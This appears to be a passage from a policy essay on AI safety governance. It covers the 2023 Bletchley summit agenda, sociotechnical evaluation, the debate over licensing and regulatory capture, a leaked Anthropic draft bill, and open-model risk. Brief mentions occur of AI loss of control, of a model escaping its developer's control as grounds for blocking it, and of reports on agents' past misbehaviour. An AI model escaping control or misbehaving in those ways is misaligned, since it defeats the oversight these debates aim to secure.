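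However, the government had published the summit's five objectives before it gathered these views, so participants could more easily comment on the agenda than change it. In RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, the technology researcher Stephanie Hare argued that the official preliminary events could not replace the expertise of unions, human rights groups and people working in areas such as policing and healthcare. She pointed out that the US Senate had included such people in its first AI forum.

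### The agenda

Inviting different people to Bletchley Park would not have settled the argument about the summit's agenda. Union leaders could have attended and spent the two days discussing biological weapons. The communique's signatories did attend, and they still objected to the emphasis on frontier models.

In its introduction to the summit, one of the *AI Safety Summit* (2023) papers, the UK government said it wanted to concentrate on misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. It thought domestic regulation and existing international bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, were better places to deal with bias, misinformation and mass automation, though it did not deny that these mattered. According to Computer Weekly, Sunak said in a speech on 26 October that existential risk was nothing to lose sleep over yet, but that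 the consequences "would be incredibly serious" if it materialised. This is close to Huw Price's argument that a large enough disaster deserves attention even when it is unlikely.

This division of work is sensible as long as somebody does the other part. In the same speech, Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate AI, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. That worry was reasonable for frontier models but a poor reason to wait on hiring software or welfare decisions, where the communique's signatories could point to a decade of evidence. Abby Burke of Open Rights Group complained in the TUC announcement that British public bodies were using automated decisions that exposed citizens to error and bias. Marsh's *AI Safety Summit*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued that Britain had options other than concentrating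 entirely on frontier risks. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* was more favourable, crediting the organisers with a precisely defined scope and calling the summit a substantive contribution to global governance.

The summit did discuss present harms. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises eight roundtables, one of which covered frontier AI's effects on society, including crime, elections and inequality. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who also signed the communique, chaired that roundtable, and its participants wanted continuous evaluations that took account of how people use models in practice. The other seven covered subjects such as misuse, loss of control and what governments should do. The group on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that nobody had enough evidence to rule it out for future ones.

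US Vice President Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk" in a speech the same day (Chen, 2023, *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*). The British government also promised that its new AI Safety Institute would examine bias and disinformation as well as cyber and biological risks, though it later changed the institute's remit.

The complaint about the agenda is therefore valid as a criticism of its proportions and scope. Only one of the eight roundtables was mainly about society, and it too was about frontier models. The summit did not cover ordinary software, such as a program that rejects loan applicants.

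### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sets out a technical argument for the communique's demand that evaluators examine AI where people use it. The paper appeared in the same month as the guidance, and all 13 authors worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies for which the government wrote the guidance.

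Weidinger and colleagues borrowed from safety engineering. Engineers in industries that handled dangerous materials in tightly controlled processes used to assess how each component could fail, and treat the combined assessments as a judgment on the whole system. That approach fails when people and software interact freely, because the combination can hurt somebody even when every component does what its designers intended. They therefore proposed evaluating AI at three layers, each including more of the surroundings.

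The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts in isolation. Evaluators run fixed sets of questions, ask people to judge the outputs, attack the model or inspect its training data. Most dangerous-capability evaluations and most tests for stereotypes belong here.

At the human interaction layer, evaluators study people using the system. They ask whether it works for its purpose, who it works badly for, and whether people trust it too much. This always requires human participants, whether in experiments, user research or monitoring of real use. Evaluators can also study harm to the workers who label a model's outputs.

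The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the environment. Some of these effects are too small to notice in one person's use and can be seen only across a population. Its methods include pilot studies, gradual release, impact assessments and forecasts.

Evaluators can study the same danger at all three layers at once. For hazardous biological information, Weidinger and colleagues suggested testing whether a model can produce it, then measuring how hard it is for people to use the model for harm, and modelling how a new biological hazard might spread. The framework therefore covers catastrophic risks as well as present harms.

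They also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most tested capabilities, and three-quarters covered only text. Eighty-three evaluated unfair or toxic representation, but many of those on discrimination looked only at skin colour or binary gender. Quality also varied. An earlier study had found that one test of harmful stereotypes relied on associations between pairs of words, some of them harmless, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon". A company could follow the British guidance, test its model for bias and still learn little about whether it would discriminate against anyone.

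### A hiring tool at each layer

Weidinger and colleagues use the example of misinformation to illustrate the layers, but the differences are easier to see with a hypothetical hiring tool. Suppose a software firm uses a language model to read and score job applications.

The firm can first test the model alone by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and checking whether names common in one ethnic group get lower scores. Suppose it finds a small gap. Both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, but one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower.

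How much that gap matters depends on how selective the employer is. If a recruiter sets the pass mark so that half of the higher-scoring group gets an interview, about 42% of the other group does too, which is 84% of the higher rate. If a recruiter with hundreds of applications sets the mark so that only 5% of the higher-scoring group passes, about 3.25% of the other group does, which is 65% of the higher rate. American regulators have a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 80% as a warning of discrimination, so the same model would trigger the warning only with the more selective recruiter.

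Recruiters also differ in how much they trust a score. Researchers could give recruiters the same applications with and without the tool and compare whom they shortlist. After launch, the firm could monitor real decisions, including how often recruiters overrule the tool and for which applicants.

Another problem arises when many employers buy the same product. If an applicant has a one-in-five chance of an interview at each of ten companies, and the companies judge independently, the chance of at least one interview is about 89%. If all ten rely on the same score and pass mark, an applicant rejected by one is rejected by all, and the chance stays at 20%. Watching the recruiters at one company would not reveal this, but a government could look for it by comparing who remains out of work in industries that have adopted the tool and in those that have not.

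Weidinger and colleagues similarly say that model developers should mainly test capabilities, that the firms building applications should study how people use them, and that governments and other outsiders are often best placed to assess effects on society. The British guidance covers model developers thoroughly, but it applies to the hiring firm only if a developer requires its customers to run their own tests, and it leaves effects on society mostly to voluntary research.

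The main difficulty with testing in use is timing, as Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge. Later tests are more accurate than early ones but leave less opportunity to change the design. An employer can pilot a hiring tool on a small scale if applicants can appeal and somebody corrects the mistakes, but nobody can run a pilot to find out whether a model helps people start a pandemic. That is a good reason to test for dangerous capabilities before release, but it barely applies to most of the examples in the letter to Sunak.

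### Whether a model can be safe

Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton critic of AI hype, and Sayash Kapoor took the objection further in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in March 2024. They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a harmful website. The email's text may only mention an urgent deadline. The harm lies in the website, which isn't part of the model's input. A developer could prevent this use only by stopping the model from writing any similar email, which would also block honest customers. Similarly, someone who wants to mislead people about vaccines can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context afterwards.

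They concluded that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners, and that red teaming should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, so that others can prepare. They also wanted outsiders to lead the red teaming, because a developer has little reason to look hard for misuse it can't prevent.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim was narrower than their title suggests. They were writing mainly about misuse, and thought the argument applied less strongly to bias and accidents. They wanted models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context. They also saw some use in safety testing and safety training.

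Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some precautions belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. Given those exceptions, the two sides' positions are close. Testing is also useful because a model that really cannot find or exploit software flaws is harmless in that respect wherever people use it, while the safety of a more capable model depends on who has access and how good the defences are.

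Anthropic's decision to limit access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 fits both positions. The company acted on what the model could do, but its remedy was to give selected companies time to repair their software. The phishing example is now somewhat dated, because an AI agent that writes the email, builds the website and collects the passwords has much more of the context than a chatbot did in 2024. However, a careful criminal can still split the job among several models so that none has the whole plan.

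The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, published *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) in *Science* before the summit. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit both the current and the potential dangers of advanced AI. Nelson later signed the communique.

Their title asks who gets to define safety. Tests cannot answer that, because someone has to choose which harms to measure and what result counts as good enough. Weidinger and colleagues thought that such thresholds need the backing of legitimate institutions, with a role for the people AI may affect. The complaints about invitations and about the agenda are connected, since the people invited help decide which harms should be tested for.

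Mike Solana of the investment firm Founders Fund objected to broadening the meaning of safety. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, he called the confusion of terms "totally absurd". He thought that preventing human extinction was obviously different from adjusting the diversity of the people in generated pictures. The two problems do differ, and a minister with one budget for "AI safety" should know which of them it will pay for. But Solana's objection is to using one word for both, and Lazar and Nelson were also making a claim about method, which applies to catastrophic dangers too. *What Is AI Safety?* offers a simpler way to settle the quarrel over the word by judging each effort to prevent harm on its merits.

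### Testing in use by 2026

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper about disagreements among the people who label data for language models, restates the three layers and repeats that capability tests are not enough to demonstrate real-world harm.

Some of the clearest progress has been in research on biological weapons. The laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues was a large-scale evaluation of human interaction. Its result differed from those of computer-based tasks, which is good evidence for the technical objection, and it comes from the subject that the safety community cares about most.

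Most evidence about wider effects has come after models were already in use, from sources such as Epoch AI's count of software flaws and OpenAI's reports on past misbehavior by its agents.

Most of the company policies that METR compared still rely on capability thresholds, much as the British government suggested in 2023. Trials with human participants can help a company judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they are slow and expensive.

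None of these studies measured whether a model leads recruiters to reject the wrong applicants or landlords to turn away the wrong tenants. Testing in use seems to have advanced furthest for the dangers that the 2023 lists put first. This may be partly because a frontier developer can recruit volunteers for a laboratory trial but usually doesn't run the hiring software built on its model or see what happens to the applicants. The employers who do see what happens were not among the companies that the guidance addressed.

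## The licensing proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

All three 2023 lists were voluntary, so no company could use them to keep a rival out of the market. The charge that safety rules protect the largest companies became more serious once people proposed making the same practices law. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said much the same soon afterwards. OpenAI had the best-known AI product in the world at the time, so people wondered what it hoped to gain.

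### From standards to licences

In July Anderljung and colleagues published a much more detailed proposal. Eight of the 24 authors listed an AI developer among their affiliations (four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI), and a ninth had done the work as an OpenAI contractor. Of the six main contributors, three worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The other authors came from GovAI, universities, think tanks and a law firm. Those listed as authors did not necessarily endorse everything in the paper.

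"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, because dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and a model can spread quickly once someone steals, copies or publishes it. It called for governments to sponsor safety standards, written with the help of AI ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives. Companies would have to register and report on their most advanced work, with protection for whistleblowers, so that regulators knew what was being developed.

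The standards would then need enforcement. The mildest option was voluntary certification. A stronger one was a regulator that could demand information, name offenders publicly, fine them or bar them from the market. The strongest was licensing. A company might need a licence to release a model widely, as a drug maker needs approval to sell a medicine. It might even need one to train a model, because thieves could steal the model or the developer could use it internally before its release. A training licence could require good security and a risk assessment.

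Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest work, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, though critics often wrote as if it were the whole proposal. They warned that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 could be an excessive burden. Altman had attached fewer qualifications when he asked the Senate for licensing.

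"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed standards close to the 2023 lists, including tests for dangerous capabilities and outside scrutiny. In several footnotes, it cited the GovAI survey's high levels of agreement as support. Anderljung and Jonas Schuett worked on both papers. A lab's existing practice could become a survey item, then a point of expert consensus, and then a proposed legal standard, with some of the same people involved throughout.

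Anderljung and colleagues anticipated most of the objections. They accepted that the costs of compliance slow innovation, that licences could concentrate power in the companies that hold them, and that rules based on private-sector expertise might favour industry. They wrote that even a well-informed regulator "can increase the power of incumbents". They suggested subsidies for smaller organisations, action against abuses of market dominance, a waiting period before regulators could take jobs with the companies they had regulated, and independent expertise. They also suggested exempting every model trained with fewer than roughly 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. However, they did not say which agency should carry out these measures, and they gave most of the safeguards only a sentence or two.

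### Three routes to capture

In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because they can shape it to their own advantage. Regulatory capture now means, more broadly, that regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence helped to produce it. A law that serves the public is therefore not capture, even if companies lobbied for it. Capture can produce rules that are too weak as well as rules that are too strict.

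AI regulation may be unusually prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to how fast the technology develops, the concentration of resources in a few firms, and how much more those firms know than regulators do. Officials who know they lack expertise ask for help, and the people best able to give it usually have a stake in what the officials decide.

Critics of the safety agenda have described at least three ways regulatory capture could happen, which people often conflate. In the first, complying with a rule costs about the same whatever a company's size, so small rivals can't afford it. In the second, companies set the agenda by deciding which risks, tests and remedies officials consider. In the third, officials, researchers and companies share funding and staff and come to see the subject in the same way. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) counts overlapping professional networks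 among the subtler forms of capture, which need no bribery or bad faith.

To illustrate the cost mechanism, suppose a rule costs every AI developer $5 million a year in audits, security and legal work. Two developers each charge $200 per customer per year and keep 15% of that as profit.

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100,000 | 50 million |
| Revenue | $20 million | $10 billion |
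| Profit before the rule | $3 million | $1.5 billion |
| Cost of the rule per customer | $50 | $0.10 |
| Result after the rule | $2 million loss | $1.495 billion profit |

To pass the cost on, the small developer would have to raise its price by 25%, while the large one would have to add only ten cents. The large company could even profit from the rule, without lying about safety. It earns $30 a year from each customer, so if two such rivals closed and all 200,000 of their customers switched to it, it would gain $6 million a year, more than it pays to comply.

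With an exemption for small models, the small developer in the example would probably pay nothing, because it would never train a model with 10²⁶ operations. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford the paperwork too. Jeremy Howard, a critic of licensing, put the cost of training GPT-4 at perhaps $100 million, and a rule that cost $5 million to comply with would add 5% to that.

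But the exemption may not last. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same computing power, so Anderljung and colleagues suggested that the threshold could fall over time. If it halved every year, after five years it would cover training runs one thirty-second as large, and computing would probably be cheaper too. They also tentatively suggested minimum requirements for open-sourcing models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold, since others could download and further train them. Size thresholds are a good answer to the general complaint about small firms, but a weaker answer to developers who publish their weights.

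### Who made the charge

Early critics of licensing meant different things by capture. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) published *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* on 10 June, a month before the detailed proposal came out. They were responding to the general idea that AI should be treated like nuclear weapons or human cloning, with only licensed organisations allowed to build the most advanced models. Their subtitle was "Non-proliferation only benefits incumbents".

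Capture was one of five risks they saw in leaving the technology to a handful of companies. Another was that many products would share the same security weaknesses. People might also get the same result wherever they turned, as when ten employers reject a job applicant because of the same score. And a few companies would decide what counts as acceptable speech and influence what people think. These other four risks would apply just as well to a market that became concentrated without any regulation.

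Howard, who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote the longest reply to Anderljung and colleagues, who had thanked him for feedback. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) started from the claim that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, just as nobody can guarantee that a computer or a pen is. He argued that a regulator who demands a guarantee will therefore end up allowing the public only a restricted service, such as a chatbot, while people inside the companies keep the full model. If AI becomes extremely powerful, those people will too, and they can use the model to build better ones while everyone else falls further behind.

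Howard thought licences would make this worse because a newcomer would need permission to compete, and the board that granted it might become the most powerful group in the world. Howard preferred to regulate risky uses, make the people responsible for harm liable, and require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

Ordinary regulatory capture was a fairly small part of this argument. If AI turned out to be merely useful, Howard expected the proposal to cause at worst "some regulatory capture of a fairly valuable product space", which people could live with. He was more worried about what would happen if the safety advocates were right about how powerful AI would become. The essay is more interesting than the usual complaint about red tape because it accepts the advocates' premise.

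However, Howard also argued that controls on models were pointless, since thieves could copy the weights and volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train new ones. Rules this easy to evade would probably not give a few companies unmatched power. Howard's answer was that the controls would shut out the law-abiding public but not criminals, governments or rich companies. That is possible, but it would leave many groups with power, which fits less well with the warning about a single licensing board.

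The accusation became more personal in the autumn. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. Yann LeCun of Meta accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic by name of trying to capture AI regulation. Ng and LeCun were mostly describing the cost mechanism, but they also made a claim about motive.

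The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, was more concerned about the policy agenda. In April 2023 it had argued that a policy built around audits of algorithms could strengthen the big companies instead of holding them to account. This criticism applies to the 2023 lists more directly than the arguments about licensing do, because all three lists recommend outside testing.

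In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the AI safety funder, was paying for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. In December it reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to fund fellows who worked on AI for senators. The two networks were separate, and their funders did not necessarily want the same laws.

### Seventeen interviews

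Wei and colleagues made the most systematic early attempt to study how companies were influencing American AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics or researchers, and ten with people in American, European and British civil society. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviews were anonymous because people rarely discuss lobbying frankly on the record.

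The interviewer asked each interviewee what AI regulation should achieve and what the companies wanted, then presented a table of possible methods of influence and asked which mattered most. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and companies' control of information in 9.

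Most interviewees feared that companies would bring about weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed the version of the charge that Ng and LeCun made famous, that companies use regulation to affect competition, and two of those three were sceptical. One thought AI developers had not yet made enough money to bother protecting their market. The other said the idea that regulation keeps out competitors "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

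They said more about agenda-setting. One interviewee worried that the White House commitments and Anthropic's own safety policy were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. An AI ethics researcher said that a focus on text and image generation let companies avoid questions about policing, surveillance and military use. A former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics. These comments are among the best expert evidence for the ethics critics' complaint that the lists shaped what counted as safety.

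Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation, which makes it hard to say when a policy goes against the public interest. Wei and colleagues warn that an accusation of capture can be premature while debate continues.

The sample was small and not random, and showing people a list of methods may have prompted them to mention some of those methods. The study also records what informed people believed about companies' influence, not how much influence companies had. One reason for doubting the competition theory now looks weaker. By October 2026, Doescher was arguing in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic could not afford to lose what was effectively an oligopoly unless its revenue kept accelerating.

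### What the companies did next

If the leading developers wanted compliance costs to drive out their rivals, they should have campaigned for demanding laws and against exemptions for small firms, but for the most part they did the opposite. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private, and one congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Lab staff in the GovAI survey were also less supportive than other respondents of registering large training runs with the state. In 2024 most of the large developers opposed SB 1047, California's first frontier safety bill.

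Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked at more recent behaviour. They listed 27 methods of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which were from Reuters. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires companies to be left alone. The paper comes from the AI ethics tradition and mainly criticises companies that weaken or ignore the law.

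The count is only a rough guide because it depends on what journalists chose to cover. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture has occurred, and they define capture broadly enough to include disputed readings of existing copyright and labour law. But if the main strategy were to demand strict safety rules, the most common argument would probably be about safety.

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also funded opposition to regulation through Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency therefore seems a poor guide to what OpenAI's leaders did later. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for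 regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. It suggests that schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies might also try to influence a regulator to protect themselves from AI.

Anthropic is the main exception. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that hurt start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the California law it had supported exempted smaller companies.

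By Amodei's own account, Anthropic lobbied extensively. 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report from December, summarises a long post in which Amodei described drafting alternative structures for SB 1047 and telephoning the governor. In 2025 and 2026 Anthropic funded opposition to Leading the Future. It promoted bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts that were stronger than California's later law, and Amodei thought it had played a key role in Illinois. Angry readers asked why the head of a private company was designing American law. Some suspected that the real aim was to hold back open models that threatened Anthropic's business.

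This partly fits the cost mechanism's prediction, because a large developer did campaign for binding rules. The exemptions fit it less well, since the companies left to bear the costs were mostly Anthropic's largest competitors, several of them much richer. The suspicion about open models is harder to dismiss. Howard had pointed out in 2023 that an open model can never offer the same guarantees as a closed one, even if a developer trains both in the same way on the same data, because users can retrain the open model. A rule requiring such guarantees would therefore exclude open models, whatever their size or budget. The lobbying record can't establish whether Anthropic wanted that result.

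Anthropic's behaviour fits agenda-setting much better. If companies set the agenda, laws should come to resemble what those companies already do. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies have a reason to turn their own practices into law, because doing so avoids new costs and forces competitors up to their level. Amodei's post describes Anthropic supplying the structure and wording of bills as well as opinions.

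The theory about funding and staff is the hardest to test, since it makes no clear prediction about which laws will follow. The connections are well documented, but their effect on legislation is not. According to Wei and colleagues, Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from European rules. In the US, one former congressional staffer thought that having more technical experts in Congress made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Both examples suggest influence towards weaker rules, whereas critics of the fellows funded by Open Philanthropy feared too much attention to catastrophic risk.

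### Anthropic's draft bill

The clearest test so far came on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

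Independent evaluators would register with the department and test the companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the companies could pay these evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

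Anthropic's draft differed greatly from the licence that Altman had requested, which would have required a company to get permission before releasing a model. To stop a release under the draft, the government would have had to prove in court that it was about to cause a disaster. The draft allowed only catastrophes as grounds, so a regulator could not have used it to stop a model for discriminating against people.

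The loudest objections came from people who wanted stricter safety rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, and concluded that Anthropic's business interests seemed to have outweighed its concern for safety. Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and arguably made dangerous releases even harder to stop. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

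Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had anticipated this problem in *Regulatory Markets*, a paper he co-wrote. *Regulatory Markets* proposed that governments license private regulators and let AI companies choose among them. It warned that these regulators, who would be selling their services to the companies they oversaw, might help those companies cheat. Under this scheme the government would at least decide who was fit to regulate, a provision the leaked draft left out.

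Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the text only put the company's published proposals into legislative language, at the request of a few congressional offices, and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, found this unconvincing, because a draft that a company circulates becomes a starting point for negotiation. Anthropic told lawmakers that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

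According to 凤凰网, Amodei later took responsibility for the mistakes and admitted that he had never read the draft, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. That may well be true, but it isn't very reassuring about how the company handles its influence. By then Amodei had publicly appealed again for binding rules on all frontier companies. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported on 1 December that the appeal was poorly received outside Anthropic.

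The draft is poor evidence that safety laws are a plot to crush small rivals, because a company with that aim would want strict rules and a powerful regulator, and this bill would have created neither. It is much better evidence that companies would steer legislation towards weak requirements of their own design, as most of the 17 interviews suggested in 2024. It was not yet a case of capture, since Congress had not passed it and the critics had forced at least one change.

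### Motives and merits

Defenders of licensing also reply, more generally, that a company's interest in a rule doesn't make the rule wrong. An established airline may welcome safety inspections partly because they burden cheaper competitors, but the inspections may still make passengers safer. Support for licensing also came from outside the companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the institute and Encode Justice backed a tiered federal system like one that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. Anderljung and colleagues cite an American poll from April 2023 in which 70% of respondents supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance.

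The reply is sound, but motives still matter when outsiders can't check the facts. If a company is the main source of evidence about how dangerous its models are, or what a test can detect, its self-interest is a good reason to seek a second opinion. This supports giving independent evaluators and public researchers access to models more than it supports rejecting rules.

Licensing may also be a bad idea for reasons unrelated to who wants it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined whether governments could approve frontier models much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and concluded that a simple version of this approach would suit frontier AI badly. Daniel Carpenter is a leading scholar of both drug regulation and regulatory capture.

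The accusers' interests deserve the same scrutiny. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave away its models and had an obvious interest in avoiding limits on doing so. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, and Sacks came to the White House from venture capital. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of corporate accusations that serve the accuser, and their examples include those made by LeCun and Andreessen Horowitz. They also cite research by Adler (2021) on Boston's taxi trade, where talk of regulatory capture helped to legitimise deregulation.

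## The joint statement on openness and the marginal risk of open models

Open-source developers feared that safety rules would exclude them, and the 2023 lists gave them some reason to. Most of the GovAI panel agreed that labs should keep powerful models closed unless they could show that releasing them was safe enough. In September, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) made the fullest case for withholding some models. In October, the UK government warned that nobody can withdraw an open model once it has been released.

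The British guidance was milder than its critics tended to assume. It advised developers to release a model in small or reversible ways first, so that they could notice harm while they could still limit it. It recommended letting outside evaluators retrain a model and test it without its safeguards, because anyone who downloads an open model can do the same. It also said that the benefits of open models for researchers "may in some cases outweigh these potential risks".

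Seger and colleagues worked mostly at GovAI, and five of them, including Dreksler and Schuett, had also co-written the survey paper. They began by conceding that open-sourcing had done much more good than harm for most software and most AI, and that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough to cause the most extreme harms. Their argument was about models they expected soon.

Openness makes a model safer if it helps defenders more than attackers. It usually does with ordinary software, because people find and patch flaws, and users install the patches. Seger and colleagues gave four reasons to expect the opposite for very capable models. Attackers can remove a model's safeguards and train it to do new and dangerous things. They can study the weights to find weaknesses they would otherwise have missed. Researchers need a lot of time and money to find a model's flaws, and often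 don't know how to fix them. When a developer does publish a fix, nobody can make users install it, and those who want to exploit the flaw are the least likely to do so.

Seger and colleagues therefore recommended that developers assess what a model could do after hostile retraining, and keep the riskiest models closed "at least initially", until society had better defences. Developers could pursue some of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as releasing a model in stages, giving researchers and auditors deeper access, and letting more people take part in decisions about AI. Seger and colleagues admitted that these alternatives had shortcomings too. They also recommended that governments enforce safety measures through liability, licences or fines when the stakes were high enough.

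### What the signatories agreed on

Mozilla published the joint statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley Park summit opened. Its signatories called the idea that tight proprietary control was the only way to protect people from large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They warned that a rush towards the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power, and described openness as "an antidote, not a poison".

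Seger and colleagues, the British government and the GovAI panel had all suggested closing some models under some conditions, but none had claimed that proprietary control was the only way. The statement works better as an answer to what its signatories feared would come next, such as the licensing agency that Sam Altman had requested in May.

By Mozilla's count, 1,821 people signed the statement. No company signed as an organization, but people from Meta, Mistral and Andreessen Horowitz did. So did critics of large technology companies, including Raji, Birhane, Buolamwini, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute. Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake signed the statement and then the civil society communique at the summit.

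The signatories admitted that they held different views on how developers should manage and release open models. That helps explain how so many people could agree, but it also meant that the statement didn't answer the GovAI survey's question of what a developer should have to show before releasing a powerful model. The signatories conceded that open models carry risks, but replied that proprietary technology does too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. Both claims compare open models with closed ones, so evidence could settle them, but the statement offered none.

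Some critics of the large companies thought that "open" AI could entrench them further, as David Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker had argued in August 2023 in a paper titled "Open (For Business)". Hardly anyone else can afford the computing power, data and labour needed to build a large model from scratch. When a company gives away a model, or the software for building models, outsiders improve it for free and the company's tools become the standard that everyone else has to work with. Companies can also use the good reputation of open source to argue against regulation. West and Kak both worked at AI Now but emphasised different sides of this issue.

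Training Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, took 3.3 million hours of processor time, which would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. Anyone could download the model, but few university departments could have trained it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) gave these figures in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* and accepted much of Widder, West and Whittaker's argument. They thought open models could increase competition among companies that build products on them, but probably would not reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply computing power and specialised chips.

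### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues wanted to make the dispute about danger more precise. Their paper has 25 authors, at least nine of whom had signed the joint statement, so they weren't neutral. Their central idea is marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds beyond what closed models and existing tools, such as web search, already make possible. A language model that explains how a virus spreads adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia.

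They proposed six steps for assessing a particular kind of misuse:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences and how well they work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
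6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

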